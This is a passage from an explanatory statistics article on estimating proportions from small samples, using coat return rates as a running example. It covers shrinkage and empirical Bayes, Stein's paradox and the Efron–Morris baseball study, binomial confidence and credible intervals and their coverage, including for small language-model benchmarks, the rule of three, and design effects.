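Each estimate is halfway between the sample proportion and 20%, because each coat has as many imaginary buyers as real ones. The values of r and m happen to match the shop's earlier guesses, so the new coat's estimate after three returns is still 38%. If r and m are right, shrinkage reduces the typical error for coats with ten buyers from 12.1 points to 8.5.

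If the shop forgot to subtract the noise, it would get m = 4.5 and an estimate of 52% for the new coat. Holsbø and Perduca omit this step in their study of Norwegian crime rates and fit the beta distribution directly to the observed rates, so their prior strength of 922 inhabitants is probably too low.

When the groups have different sizes, the average of 1/n across the groups can replace 1/n in the formula for V. This is simple but lets very small groups add a lot of noise. A computer can instead search for the r and m that make all the counts most probable under the beta-binomial formula. This method makes better use of the larger groups.

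### When shrinkage changes the order

Suppose the shop also has a coat that 240 of 300 buyers returned. Its sample proportion is 80%, below the new coat's 100%. With r = 20% and m = 10, its estimate is

$$\frac{240+2}{300+10}\approx 78\% $$

which is far above the new coat's 38%, so the order is reversed. Ten imaginary buyers hardly affect a record of 300 but outnumber a record of three. The new coat even falls behind the one with six returns from ten buyers, which has an estimate of 40%. Shrinkage towards a common rate can't change the order of groups that are all the same size.

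Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, examined age-adjusted rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. One city had 29% more infections than expected, with a standard error of 30 percentage points, and another had 21% more, with a standard error of 4 points. Shrinkage reversed their order, reducing the estimated excesses to 3.5% and 19%. A health service that used the unshrunk figures to decide where to send help first would probably have chosen the wrong city.

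### Stein's result

The argument so far assumes that the groups are related. In 1956, the American statistician Charles Stein proved a result that seems not to need this assumption. When three or more different quantities are measured with normal (bell-shaped) errors of a known size, there is a shrinkage method whose expected total squared error is smaller than that of the measurements themselves, whatever the true values are.

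To see why shrinkage could help, suppose there are k measurements X₁, …, X_k of true values θ₁, …, θ_k, and each error has a variance of 1. If we multiply every measurement by the same number c, the expected total squared error is

$$c^2k+(1-c)^2\sum\theta_i^2$$

The first part is the remaining noise and the second is the squared bias. The total is smallest when

$$c=1-\frac{k}{k+\sum\theta_i^2}$$

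We don't know the true values, but the denominator is the average of the sum of the squared measurements, so we can use that sum in its place. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an estimate of this form, with k − 2 in the numerator:

$$\hat\theta_i=\left(1-\frac{k-2}{\sum X_j^2}\right)X_i$$

They proved that its expected total squared error is

$$k-(k-2)^2\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{\sum X_j^2}\right]$$

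where E stands for the average over repeated measurements. The unadjusted measurements have an expected total of k. The term being subtracted is always positive when k is at least three, so the new total is always smaller. If all the true values are zero, it is only 2, however many measurements there are. If they are far from zero, the saving is tiny. With one or two measurements, no method is better for all true values.

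Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, note that the estimates can move towards any fixed point, not only zero. The estimates can also move towards the average of the measurements, but this requires at least four measurements because the average is itself an estimate.

The quantities don't have to be related, which is why people call the result *Stein's paradox*. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, discusses an example in which the share of foreign cars in Chicago is estimated together with the success rates of 18 baseball players, which average about 27%. If 40% of the sampled cars are foreign, shrinkage lowers that estimate towards 27%. If we recorded the 60% that are domestic instead, shrinkage would lower that figure too, implying that more than 40% are foreign. Either choice reduces the expected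 total error across all 19 quantities, but the theorem gives no reason to believe one estimate for cars over the other.

The theorem also doesn't apply exactly to counts. Suppose a shop sells three kinds of coat, and buyers never return the first two and always return the third. The sample proportions will always be exactly right, so any shrinkage makes them worse. The title of *Stein's paradox is impossible in problems with finite sample space* states the general result, which covers return counts because a fixed number of buyers can produce only finitely many outcomes. The case for shrinking the coats' rates therefore depends on the coats being reasonably similar.

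### The baseball study

Efron and Morris tested Stein's method on batting averages from the 1970 American baseball season. A batting average is the share of a player's official turns at bat (at-bats) that produce a hit. They took 18 players with 45 at-bats each early in the season and predicted their averages for the rest of it. They included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, to make the test harder. The other 17 were all the players listed with exactly 45 at-bats in the *New York Times* on either of two dates.

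The errors in batting averages are only roughly normal, and their size depends on the player's true rate. Efron and Morris therefore converted the averages to a scale on which the errors have nearly the same variance for every player. On that scale, they moved each average 79% of the way towards the group average, then converted the results back.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
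|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 40.0% | 29.0% | 34.6% |
| F. Robinson | 37.8% | 28.6% | 29.8% |
| F. Howard | 35.6% | 28.1% | 27.6% |
| Johnstone | 33.3% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Berry | 31.1% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Spencer | 31.1% | 27.3% | 27.0% |
| Kessinger | 28.9% | 26.8% | 26.3% |
| Alvarado | 26.7% | 26.4% | 21.0% |
| Santo | 24.4% | 25.9% | 26.9% |
| Swoboda | 24.4% | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Unser | 22.2% | 25.4% | 26.4% |
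| Williams | 22.2% | 25.4% | 25.6% |
| Scott | 22.2% | 25.4% | 30.3% |
| Petrocelli | 22.2% | 25.4% | 26.4% |
| Rodriguez | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.6% |
| Campaneris | 20.0% | 24.9% | 28.5% |
| Munson | 17.8% | 24.4% | 31.6% |
| Alvis | 15.6% | 23.9% | 20.0% |

On the converted scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the early averages and 5.01 for the shrunken estimates. *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* (Albert, 2024) gives the totals on the ordinary scale as 0.077 and 0.022, which correspond to typical errors of 6.5 and 3.5 percentage points. Shrinkage gave a better prediction for 15 of the 18 players, all except Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez.

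The study is good evidence against relying on a player's 45 at-bats alone, but weaker evidence that 79% was the right amount of shrinkage. Predicting the early group average of 26.5% for every player would have given a total squared error of about 0.024, almost as good as Stein's method. The early records gave very little information about which players were better.

The beta-binomial steps lead to the same conclusion. The early averages have a variance of 0.00485, of which binomial noise accounts for almost 0.0043. The remaining variance gives a prior strength of about 370 at-bats, so a player's own 45 get only 11% of the weight. Clemente's estimate is 28%, slightly below Efron and Morris's 29%, because their method includes a correction for the small number of players.

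### Tests on crime rates and simulated groups

Shrinkage helps less when the groups are larger. Holsbø and Perduca's prior adds 922 imaginary inhabitants to each Norwegian town, including five with a report of violent crime. This lowers the rate for the small town of Hasvik from 1.8% to 1.2%, which is still the highest in the country. It raises Selbu's rate from 0.17% to 0.24% and leaves Oslo's practically unchanged.

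To test the method, they treated each town's average rate over several years as its true rate and simulated the number of reports 100,000 times. The average total squared error was 0.00054 with shrinkage and 0.00066 without it, a reduction of 18%, compared with about 70% in the baseball study. Most Norwegian towns have thousands of inhabitants, so a town's own record should get more weight than a player's 45 at-bats.

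A simulation on the data science blog Skeptric used 14 groups with between 14 and 471 cases each, whose true rates came from a beta distribution with a mean of one third. Shrinkage reduced the typical error from about 11 percentage points to 6, with most of the gain in the smallest groups. One group had 8 successes in 14 cases, or 57%, although its true rate was 26%. Shrinkage lowered the estimate to 42%, which was still too high but much closer. Another group had 23 successes in 42 cases, or 55%, and a true rate of 53%. Shrinkage made this estimate worse by lowering it to 47%, because the method can't distinguish an unusually high true rate from a high result due to chance.

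### Outliers and lower total error

Clemente had the same problem. His average for the rest of the season was 34.6%, so the early figure of 40% was too high by 5.4 points and the shrunken estimate was too low by 5.6. His earlier seasons had shown that he was an outstanding hitter, but the method used only the 45 at-bats.

Shrinkage makes estimates less accurate for groups whose true rates are far from the common rate. For coats with ten buyers each, r = 20% and m = 10, shrinkage has a smaller mean squared error than the sample proportion when the true return rate is between about 6% and 47%, and a larger one outside that range. If the beta-binomial model is right, about 14% of coats are outside it. For a coat with a true rate of 60%, the shrinkage estimates average 40%, and the typical error rises from 15 points to 21.

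Efron and Morris suggest limiting how far any estimate can move from the group's own record. In theory, Stein's method can make the expected squared error for one of 18 players as much as 4.6 times as large as without shrinkage. One of their limits reduces this to 1.5 times while keeping 80% of the expected saving in total error. A limit helps when an extreme record reflects real ability but hurts when it reflects luck. This one gives Clemente an estimate of 35.1%, very close to the later result, but it also gives Thurman Munson 21.8% instead of 24.4%, and Munson went on to hit 31.6%.

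### Choosing which groups to pool

Shrinking groups toward a common rate can make all the estimates worse if the groups don't belong together. Morris warns that including a new product's success rate with the 18 batting averages, or even a pitcher's batting average, would probably reduce accuracy for both kinds of group. Pitchers are chosen for their throwing and usually bat badly.

Suppose the manager accidentally includes a suit that the shop hires out, which all ten customers returned as agreed. The common rate rises from 20% to 26%, and the estimated prior strength falls from 10 to 2. The estimate for the new coat rises from 38% to 70%, although there is no new information about coats.

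The shop should choose the comparison group by what it knows about the products, preferably before looking at their return rates. If it excluded every coat with a high rate, the remaining coats would look more alike than they are. The choice can be difficult, as in Holsbø and Perduca's data, where the three towns with the highest rates are all in Finnmark, a large and thinly populated county in the far north. A separate prior for each county might fit better, but it would leave fewer towns for estimating each prior.

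Another solution is to shrink each group towards a prediction based on its characteristics. Morris describes how the US Census Bureau did this for average incomes in places with fewer than 500 people, where the 1970 census sample was too small to give reliable figures. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot predicted each place's income from house values and tax records, then combined the prediction with the sample. The shop could similarly predict a coat's return rate from its price and whether it comes in half sizes, if it had enough coats to estimate both effects.

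### Estimating m from only a few groups

With twelve coats, the estimate of m is unreliable. If the shop leaves out the coat with six returns, the common rate falls to 16%, m rises from 10 to about 142, and the estimate for the new coat falls from 38% to 18%. If the shop also leaves out the coat with four returns, the remaining counts vary less than binomial noise alone would produce, so the formula gives a negative V. The usual response is to set V to zero, which gives every coat the same rate, but ten coats are far too few to support that conclusion.

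The same calculation shows that a group can influence its own prior. The estimate for the coat with six returns is 40% when the shop includes that coat in estimating r and m, but 19% when it uses only the other eleven. Holsbø and Perduca also use each town's data both to estimate the prior and to estimate that town's rate, but with several hundred towns, removing one makes little difference.

Morris recommends a correction for small numbers of groups. Underestimating V raises the weight on the common rate by more than overestimating V by the same amount lowers it, so errors in V make the weight too large on average. When the common rate is the only other quantity estimated, the correction multiplies the weight by (k − 3)/(k − 1), where k is the number of groups. For twelve coats this is 9/11, which reduces the weight from 50% to 41%. For the new coat, it reduces the weight from 77% to 63%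 and raises the estimate from 38% to 50%. Morris derived the correction for normally distributed measurements, so it is only a rough guide for three buyers, but the size of the change shows that the 38% estimate is unreliable.

The problem disappears with enough groups. *Removing observation noise from proportion data* (2025) simulates 10,000 groups of 1 to 100 people, using a related model for counts. The true prior is equivalent to observing 50 people, five of them cases, and the estimates are 50.07 people and 5.01 cases.

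### Full hierarchical models

Empirical Bayes treats the estimated r and m as the true values. A full *hierarchical model* gives r and m prior distributions and averages the results over all the values that remain plausible. To see the difference, suppose the common rate is known to be 20% and m is equally likely to be 5, 10, 20 or 50. The table compares these values of m, first using the twelve earlier coats and then also including the new coat's three returns.

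| Prior strength | Relative likelihood from twelve coats | Posterior after adding the new coat | Chance of a fourth return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 27% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 34% | 38% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 25% | 30% |
| 50 | 0.71 | 14% | 25% |

All these values of m fit the data from the twelve coats almost equally well. The new coat favours the smaller values, because three returns from three buyers are more probable if return rates differ widely. Averaging the last column over the posterior gives 38%, the same as empirical Bayes. Here the main advantage of the full model is that the shop can see how much the answer depends on m.

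The difference can be larger for questions that involve several groups. Ty Cobb, who played from 1905 to 1928, had a batting average above 40% in three seasons. Morris asked whether Cobb's true rate had ever been that high, treating the 24 seasons as groups and shrinking each towards a smooth curve through the whole career. Shrinking lowered the average for his best season, 1911, from 42.0% to 39.2%, and the probability that his true rate was at least 40% that year was 34%. Morris combined the probabilities for all the seasons as if they were independent and got an 88% chance that his true rate had reached 40% in at least one.

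Albert repeated the analysis with a full hierarchical model and got 76%. The seasons are not independent, because they depend on the same uncertain curve. If the curve is too high in one season, it is probably too high in the next. A full model can account for this. Modern software makes the calculation easy, but the analyst still has to choose the priors for r and m, and that choice can have a large effect when there are only a few groups.

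### Judging a case on its own record

A manufacturer might object if none of its ten buyers returned the coat but the shop still estimated a return rate of 10%. The two imaginary returns in that estimate come from the records of other companies' products.

The shop can reply that it is predicting what future buyers will do. If the beta-binomial model is right, coats with no returns from ten buyers have an average true return rate of 10%, so 10% is the best forecast for such a coat, even if the shop cares about no other product. Using the sample proportion also means assuming that the other coats provide no information about this one. If the manufacturer knows of a relevant difference, such as a better size guide, the shop can look for coats with similar guides and use their records.

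This reply depends on the coats being related. Stein's theorem alone wouldn't justify it, because it guarantees a smaller total error but not a better estimate for each coat. Vassend and colleagues imagine two people with the same three measurements. One wants the smallest total error and so should shrink them. The other cares about each quantity separately and doesn't have that reason to shrink them. They conclude that the choice depends partly on a person's goals, a view they call *holistic pragmatism*. They add that shrinkage can improve every estimate if the true values are close enough together, but that statisticians still have no general rule for deciding when to combine problems.

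The manufacturer's objection is stronger when the question is what someone has earned. A prize for the best batting average over the first 45 at-bats should go to Clemente for hitting 40%, whatever the forecast for the rest of the season. If the contract makes the manufacturer pay for returned coats, the manufacturer should pay for the number buyers returned. The shop needs the shrunken estimate when it decides how many more coats to order. Even then, a new manufacturer's excellent coat will look close to average until more people have bought it, so the shop may want to order a small batch to find out how good it is.

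## Stating a range around the estimate

One number is enough for a single bet on the next buyer. Suppose two shops both start from a flat prior. In one, three of three buyers have returned the coat, and in the other, 79 of 98 have. Laplace's rule gives both shops an 80% chance that the next buyer returns it. The middle 95% of the posterior runs from 40% to 99% for the smaller shop and from 72% to 87% for the larger one, but both should accept the same odds on that buyer, because the chance of a single return depends only on the average of the posterior.

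The spread does matter for a lasting decision. Suppose each shop loses money on the coat if more than half of all buyers return it. The shop with 98 buyers can stop selling it now, because every plausible rate is above 50%. The shop with three buyers still has plausible rates above and below 50%, so it may want to sell a few more coats first. Sauro and Lewis, in *Credible vs. Confidence Intervals*, give the general rule that you have enough data if you would make the same decision at both ends of the range. The rule assumes that the decision can wait. A shop that has to decide today needs the probability that the rate is above 50% and the cost of each possible mistake.

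### The textbook interval

Most introductory textbooks calculate a 95% range with the *Wald interval*:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad \hat p=\frac{x}{n},\quad z=1.96$$

The square root is the standard error, calculated with the sample proportion in place of the unknown true rate. By the central limit theorem, the proportion in a large sample roughly follows a normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) traces the interval to Laplace in 1812.

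If four of five buyers return the coat, the formula gives 80% plus or minus 35 points, or 45% to 115%. The upper end is impossible, so people usually cut it off at 100%. A unanimous sample causes a worse problem because the estimated standard error is zero. If all three of three buyers return the coat, the range runs from 100% to 100%, and if none do, it runs from 0% to 0%. The range is therefore narrowest where a small sample is most likely to mislead. Small samples are often unanimous. At a true return rate of 20%, 52% of samples of three buyers are.

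### Intervals for small samples

Wilson's interval avoids the collapse by leaving the true rate in the standard error. It contains every rate p for which the sample proportion is within z standard errors of p, using the standard error at that rate:

$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation for the two ends of the range, which are

$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z\sqrt n}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

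If the sample contains only returns, the upper end of the range is 100% and the lower end is n/(n + z²). With three buyers, the lower end is 3/6.84, or 44%.

The *Agresti–Coull interval* applies the simpler Wald formula after adding Wilson's imaginary observations:

$$\tilde p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}{n+z^2}},\qquad \tilde p=\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}$$

For 95% confidence, Agresti and Coull recommend teaching the interval with two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures added to the sample. Usability researchers call it the *adjusted Wald* interval. It is never narrower than Wilson's interval, and it can extend below 0% or above 100%, in which case we cut it off at that limit.

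The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses binomial probabilities directly, so people often call it "exact". Its lower end is the rate at which x or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which x or fewer would:

$$P(X\ge x\mid p_{\text{low}})=0.025,\qquad P(X\le x\mid p_{\text{high}})=0.025$$

If x = 0, the lower end is 0%, and if x = n, the upper end is 100%. For three returns from three buyers, the lower end solves p³ = 0.025, which gives 29%.

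A Bayesian can take the middle 95% of the posterior. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the range runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + a and n − x + b. The flat prior has a = b = 1, and Jeffreys's prior has a = b = 1/2. With three returns and a flat prior, the chance that the rate is below p is p⁴, so the ends are the fourth roots of 0.025 and 0.975.

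| Method (95%) | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 100% to 100% | 44.9% to 100% |
| Wilson | 43.9% to 100% | 37.6% to 96.4% |
| Agresti–Coull | 38.3% to 100% | 36.0% to 98.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 29.2% to 100% | 28.4% to 99.5% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 39.8% to 99.4% | 35.9% to 95.7% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys's prior | 46.4% to 100% | 37.1% to 97.7% |

The flat-prior range for three returns stops at 99.4%, leaving out the rates with the highest posterior density, because it cuts 2.5% of the posterior probability off each side. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) avoids this for Jeffreys's prior by extending the range to 0% or 100% when every outcome in the sample is the same, as in the table.

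The choice of method can change a decision. When a sample consists entirely of returns, Wilson's range lies wholly above 50% only if there are at least four buyers, while the Clopper–Pearson range requires at least six. These ranges also differ from the likelihood range with a cut-off of 1/8, which was 50% to 100% for three returns and had no confidence level.

### What the 95% refers to

The Wald, Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson ranges are *confidence intervals*. The 95% is how often, over many samples, the method should produce a range that contains the true probability. We can see this in the earlier example of 1,000 shops that each sell the coat to three buyers, with a true return rate of 20%.

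| Returns | Shops | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 56% | 0% to 71% |
| 1 | 384 | 0% to 87% | 6% to 79% | 1% to 91% |
| 2 | 96 | 13% to 100% | 21% to 94% | 9% to 99% |
| 3 | 8 | 100% to 100% | 44% to 100% | 29% to 100% |
| Shops whose range contains 20% | | 480 | 896 | 992 |

A method's *coverage* is the proportion of samples whose range contains the true rate. Here it is 48% for Wald, 90% for Wilson and 99% for Clopper–Pearson, although all three are designed for 95%. None could have exactly 95% coverage, because there are only four possible samples and each one's range either contains the true rate of 20% or doesn't.

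The Bayesian ranges are *credible intervals*. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior and this particular sample. Reading a confidence interval the same way, as people often do, can badly mislead a shop with relevant background knowledge. With a central rate of 20% and a prior strength of 10, the credible interval after three returns is 15% to 65%. Under the same prior, Wilson's range of 44% to 100% has only a 33% chance of containing the coat's return rate. Wilson's method still has the same coverage, but it doesn't use what the shop knows about coats.

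With a weak prior and a larger sample, confidence and credible intervals nearly agree. Sauro and Lewis compare them for a checkout task that 18 of 20 people completed. The adjusted Wald confidence interval is 68.7% to 98.4%. The credible interval is 69.6% to 97.0% with a flat prior and 71.6% to 97.9% with a Jeffreys prior. They conclude that both kinds of interval would usually lead to the same decision. They still recommend confidence intervals, though they grant that credible intervals are easier to explain. They suggest calling the rates inside a confidence interval "plausible", which avoids giving them a probability.

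### Coverage across different rates

Coverage depends on the true rate and can change abruptly. Wilson's range for two returns from three buyers starts at 20.8%, so it excludes a true return rate of 20% but includes one of 21%. As a result, coverage for three buyers is 90% at the first rate and 99% at the second.

Brown and colleagues found that the Wald interval's coverage jumps like this even in large samples. With 100 cases, coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%. Coverage can also fall when the sample grows. At a true rate of 0.5%, it is 94.5% with 591 cases and 79.2% with 592. When a sample has exactly one success, the upper end of its interval is just above the true rate with 591 cases but just below it with 592. About 15% of samples have exactly one success, so coverage drops by about 15 points.

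Textbooks try to prevent such failures with conditions on the sample size, for example that np and n(1 − p) must both be at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues collected the conditions from 11 popular texts and found them unreliable. With 40 cases and a true rate of 50%, np and n(1 − p) are both 20, yet coverage is only 91.9%. A shop also couldn't check this condition, because it doesn't know p.

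The alternatives do much better on average. Agresti and Coull calculated the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals over all true rates from 0% to 100%, treated as equally common:

| Method | 5 cases | 15 cases | 30 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 64.1% | 81.9% | 87.5% | 92.2% |
| Wilson | 95.5% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 96.5% |

An interval's average coverage can hide true rates at which its coverage is low. Wilson's interval has such weak spots near 0% and 100%. If 6% of buyers return the coat and a shop has three buyers, the range for one return starts at 6.1%, so the interval misses the true rate whenever anyone returns it. Its coverage is then the chance of no returns, which is 83%. Larger samples move the weak spots closer to 0% and 100% but don't remove them. With 100 cases, the lowest coverage is still about 84%, at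 true rates of 0.2% and 99.8%. The Agresti–Coull interval is safer there. According to Agresti and Coull, its coverage never falls below 92% for samples of more than ten.

The Clopper–Pearson, or "exact", 95% interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but this guarantee makes it wider. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless someone insists on the guarantee. Agresti and Coull argue that most users think of 95% as average performance over many problems, and that Wilson's interval is more accurate by that standard. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that practitioners still widely use exact intervals despite such criticism. There is a reason to use them when one wrong range could do serious harm, as with the failure rate of a safety device.

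Sauro and Lewis (2005), in *Estimating Completion Rates from Small Samples Using Binomial Confidence Intervals*, tested the methods on nine tasks from usability tests of accounting software, each with at least 49 participants. They treated the completion rate in the full group as the true rate, which ranged from 20% to 98% across the tasks. For each task they drew 10,000 random samples of 5, 10 and 15 people and counted how often each method's range contained the true rate.

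| Method | Average coverage | Task with a 97.8% completion rate, 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 72% | 10% |
| Adjusted Wald | 97% | 90% |
| Wilson | 98% | 90% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 99% | 100% |

On the easiest task, about nine in ten samples of five contained only successes, so the Wald interval shrank to the single value 100% and excluded the true success rate. Sauro and Lewis recommend the adjusted Wald interval for everyday use and the exact interval when coverage must be at least 95%. For 99% confidence, they mistakenly add 2.58 successes and 6.63 failures, but the formula requires about 3.3 of each.

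For 40 cases or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. For larger samples, they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval because it is simpler and all three are very similar at that size.

### Small tests of language models

The same problem has come up again in testing language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. A benchmark is a set of test questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Many benchmarks have thousands of questions, but specialised ones can be very small, such as a mathematics competition with 15 problems.

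Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that researchers should stop using the Wald interval for such tests. They show that it can shrink to zero width or extend past 100% on real results from a 20-question benchmark. They also simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, drawing each model's true accuracy from a flat distribution. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and the flat-prior credible interval had coverage close to their targets at every test size.

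The result for the credible interval was guaranteed, because a 95% credible interval has exactly 95% coverage on average when the true rates come from its own prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad while keeping the flat prior. The credible intervals generally did at least as well as the Wald intervals, and often better, especially on small tests.

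Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods while developing evalstats, a program that chooses an interval automatically. One was the *bootstrap*, which researchers often suggest when they doubt a textbook formula. A computer draws many new samples from the observed cases, putting each case back before the next draw, and the range covers the middle 95% of the resulting proportions. This can't help with a unanimous sample, because every new sample is unanimous too. If all three buyers returned the coat, the range is again 100% to 100%.

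Arawjo's simulated tests had true pass rates from 2% to 98%. With 15 cases, the 95% intervals had the following coverage:

| Method | Coverage, simulated tests | Coverage, samples of real results |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 85.5% |
| Wald | 69.1% | 84.9% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.3% |

In the same simulations, the Clopper–Pearson interval had 98.6% coverage. The bootstrap did so badly partly because several of the simulated pass rates were extreme. At a pass rate of 98%, 74% of tests with 15 cases have no failures. The bootstrap did better on samples from real benchmark results, but its interval still missed the true pass rate about 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Arawjo advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 cases and recommends Wilson's interval. Jeffreys's interval performed about equally well, and Arawjo chose Wilson's mainly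 to keep the program's methods consistently non-Bayesian.

### The rule of three

If an event hasn't happened in n cases, there is a quick way to find how common it could still be. At a rate of p, the chance of no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would produce such a sample at least 5% of the time solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

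$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a sample of *n* items contains no faults, the *rule of three* gives 3/*n* as an approximate 95% upper limit on the fault rate. For example, if none of 300 coats has a broken zip, the shop can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. The approximation is poor for very small samples.

| Cases with no events | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
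| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |

The rule of three is accurate enough for most purposes with 30 or more cases, but it is much too cautious with five, and with three it gives a limit of 100%. For a handful of cases, the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), needs only a calculator. If every case is a success, the same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. For example, if all three buyers return the coat, the upper limit on the share who keep it is 63%, so the lower limit on the return rate is 37%.

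This is higher than the Clopper–Pearson limit of 29% because the rule of three puts the whole 5% at one end of the range. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval allows 2.5% at each end, so the approximation becomes 3.69/n. The one-sided version is reasonable if the shop only wants to know how high the fault rate could be.

### How many cases a given precision needs

The Wald formula is a poor way to calculate a range from a few cases, but it works well enough for planning a larger sample. If we want a margin of d on either side of the estimate, we set d equal to z√(p(1 − p)/n) and solve for n:

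$$n=\frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The formula needs a guess at the true rate. The safest guess is 50%, which gives the largest n.

| Margin | Rate near 50% | Rate near 20% or 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 62 |
| 5 points | 385 | 246 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 683 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 6,147 |

Wilson's interval barely changes these numbers. At a sample proportion of 50%, its margin is z/(2√(n + z²)), so achieving a given margin takes about four fewer cases than with the Wald formula.

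To check whether the rate is below a threshold, the shop needs more cases than the table gives. Suppose the true return rate is 20% and the shop wants a range that lies wholly below 30%. With 62 buyers, the margin is about 10 points, so the whole range lies below 30% only if the sample proportion is no higher than about 20%, which happens about half the time. To have an 80% chance of getting such a range, the shop needs more than twice as many buyers.

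A fixed margin is also little use for rare events, since 5 points either way is too wide for a fault rate near 1%. The rule of three is more helpful here, and by that rule the shop needs about 300 coats without a fault to show that the rate is below 1%. If it finds a single fault, it would need to check more coats.

### Reporting the estimate and the range together

Lewis and Sauro advise reporting the estimate and the two ends of the range separately, instead of writing the estimate "plus or minus" a margin, because the centre of a good range may not be the best single estimate. For five successes in five tries, they would report the observed 100%, Laplace's estimate of 85.7% and a range of 60% to 100%. Their lower end is higher than the usual adjusted Wald limit of 51% because they use z = 1.645 when every try has the same result, which puts the whole 5% chance of error at one end.

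The estimate and the range should also use the same information. A shop that used its earlier coats to estimate a 38% return rate would confuse readers by printing Wilson's range of 44% to 100% beside it, because 38% is outside that range. It should report the credible interval from the same prior, 15% to 65%, and the three returns from three buyers, so that a reader who doubts the prior can calculate another range.

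## Checking that the observations fit the model

Every correction so far assumes the cases are exchangeable draws from the population of interest. The first three buyers of the coat may not be. They may be friends, the manager may have noticed them only because all three complained, or they may have bought the coat before the shop corrected a misleading size label. The formulas use only the counts, so they give the same answer in all these situations, and somebody has to check how the counts arose.

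### Buyers who decide together

Suppose the true return rate is 20%. Three buyers who decide separately will all return the coat 0.8% of the time, while three friends who always make the same decision will all return it 20% of the time. If half of all groups of friends decide together and the other half separately, all three friends will return it about 10% of the time, and the correlation between two friends' decisions is 0.5.

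Dependence of this kind leaves the sample proportion correct on average but makes it much more variable. Ranges are then too narrow, and the estimate moves too little towards the central rate. To measure the effect, take a cluster of m buyers (here m is a number of real buyers, not the prior strength) with correlation ρ between any two of them. The variance of their total number of returns is

$$mp(1-p)+m(m-1)\rho\,p(1-p)=mp(1-p)\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

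The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of cases by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would estimate the rate equally well. For ten buyers in two clusters of five with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the effective sample size is about 3.3.

| Ten buyers arranged as | Effective size, correlation 0.05 | Effective size, correlation 0.5 |
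|---|---|---|
| Ten separate buyers | 10 | 10 |
| Five pairs | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Two groups of five | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| One group of ten | 6.9 | 1.8 |

A correlation of 0.5 is high. In medical trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment, the correlation within a group is commonly 0.01 to 0.05 and typically below 0.2, according to Duke's *Intraclass Correlation Coefficient Cheat Sheet*. But people who shop together could easily be more alike than patients who share a doctor.

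Even a small correlation matters when the clusters are large. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) describes a trial of advice on condom use in which four doctors each recruited 32 patients. The investigator calculated that these 128 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting the expected effect. But with a correlation of 0.017, they provided only as much information as 84 independent patients, and the chance was 61%. Reaching 80% would have taken about 320 patients with four doctors (almost 80 each), but only 160 with 16 doctors (ten each). Adding clusters helps more than enlarging them because each cluster's effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, even a very large group of friends provides no more information than two independent buyers.

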